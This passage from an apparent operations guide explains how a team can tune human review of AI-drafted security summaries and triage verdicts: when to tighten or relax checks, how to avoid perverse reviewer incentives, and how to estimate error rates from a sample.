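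| Most errors caught, many false alarms | Reviewers reject on weak grounds | Ask for a specific reason, and make confirming evidence easier to find |
| One kind of error usually missed | The procedure has a gap | Add a step for that kind of error |
| A serious error in signed work | Others like it may exist | Move similar drafts up a level now, and recheck past cases |
| Good rates and few wrong drafts in two rounds | The check may be stricter than necessary | Move familiar, low-risk drafts down a level |

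One bad result is enough reason to tighten a check, but relaxing it should take at least two good rounds, because a small test can easily go well by luck. Managers shouldn't tie pay to the catch rate or the false-alarm rate alone, because reviewers could earn a bonus for catching errors by rejecting everything, or avoid a penalty for false alarms by approving everything.

If reviewers reject wrong drafts no more often than correct ones, their sign-offs give colleagues false confidence. The team should stop relying on those sign-offs and have analysts write the summaries and triage recommendations themselves until a redesigned check passes a test.

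A check that works may still take more staff time than it saves. Suppose reviewers judge a random sample of 300 low-risk benign verdicts without seeing the AI's answer, and find no errors. The upper limit of the true error rate is then roughly three divided by the sample size, or 1%. If the reviewers catch only 83% of errors, as the control group did in Microsoft's trial, the limit rises to about 1.2%. By the rule for choosing a level of checking, and with the same assumptions as in the phishing example, individual review would then save time only if a missed attack took up more than about 10 staff hours. The team can drop the individual check for alerts where a missed attack would take up much less time than that.

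Reviewing the sample would take about 38 hours, mostly spent settling false alarms, so it makes sense only for high-volume alert types. The team should also keep reviewing a smaller random sample after it drops the check, because otherwise it could not tell when the error rate rises.
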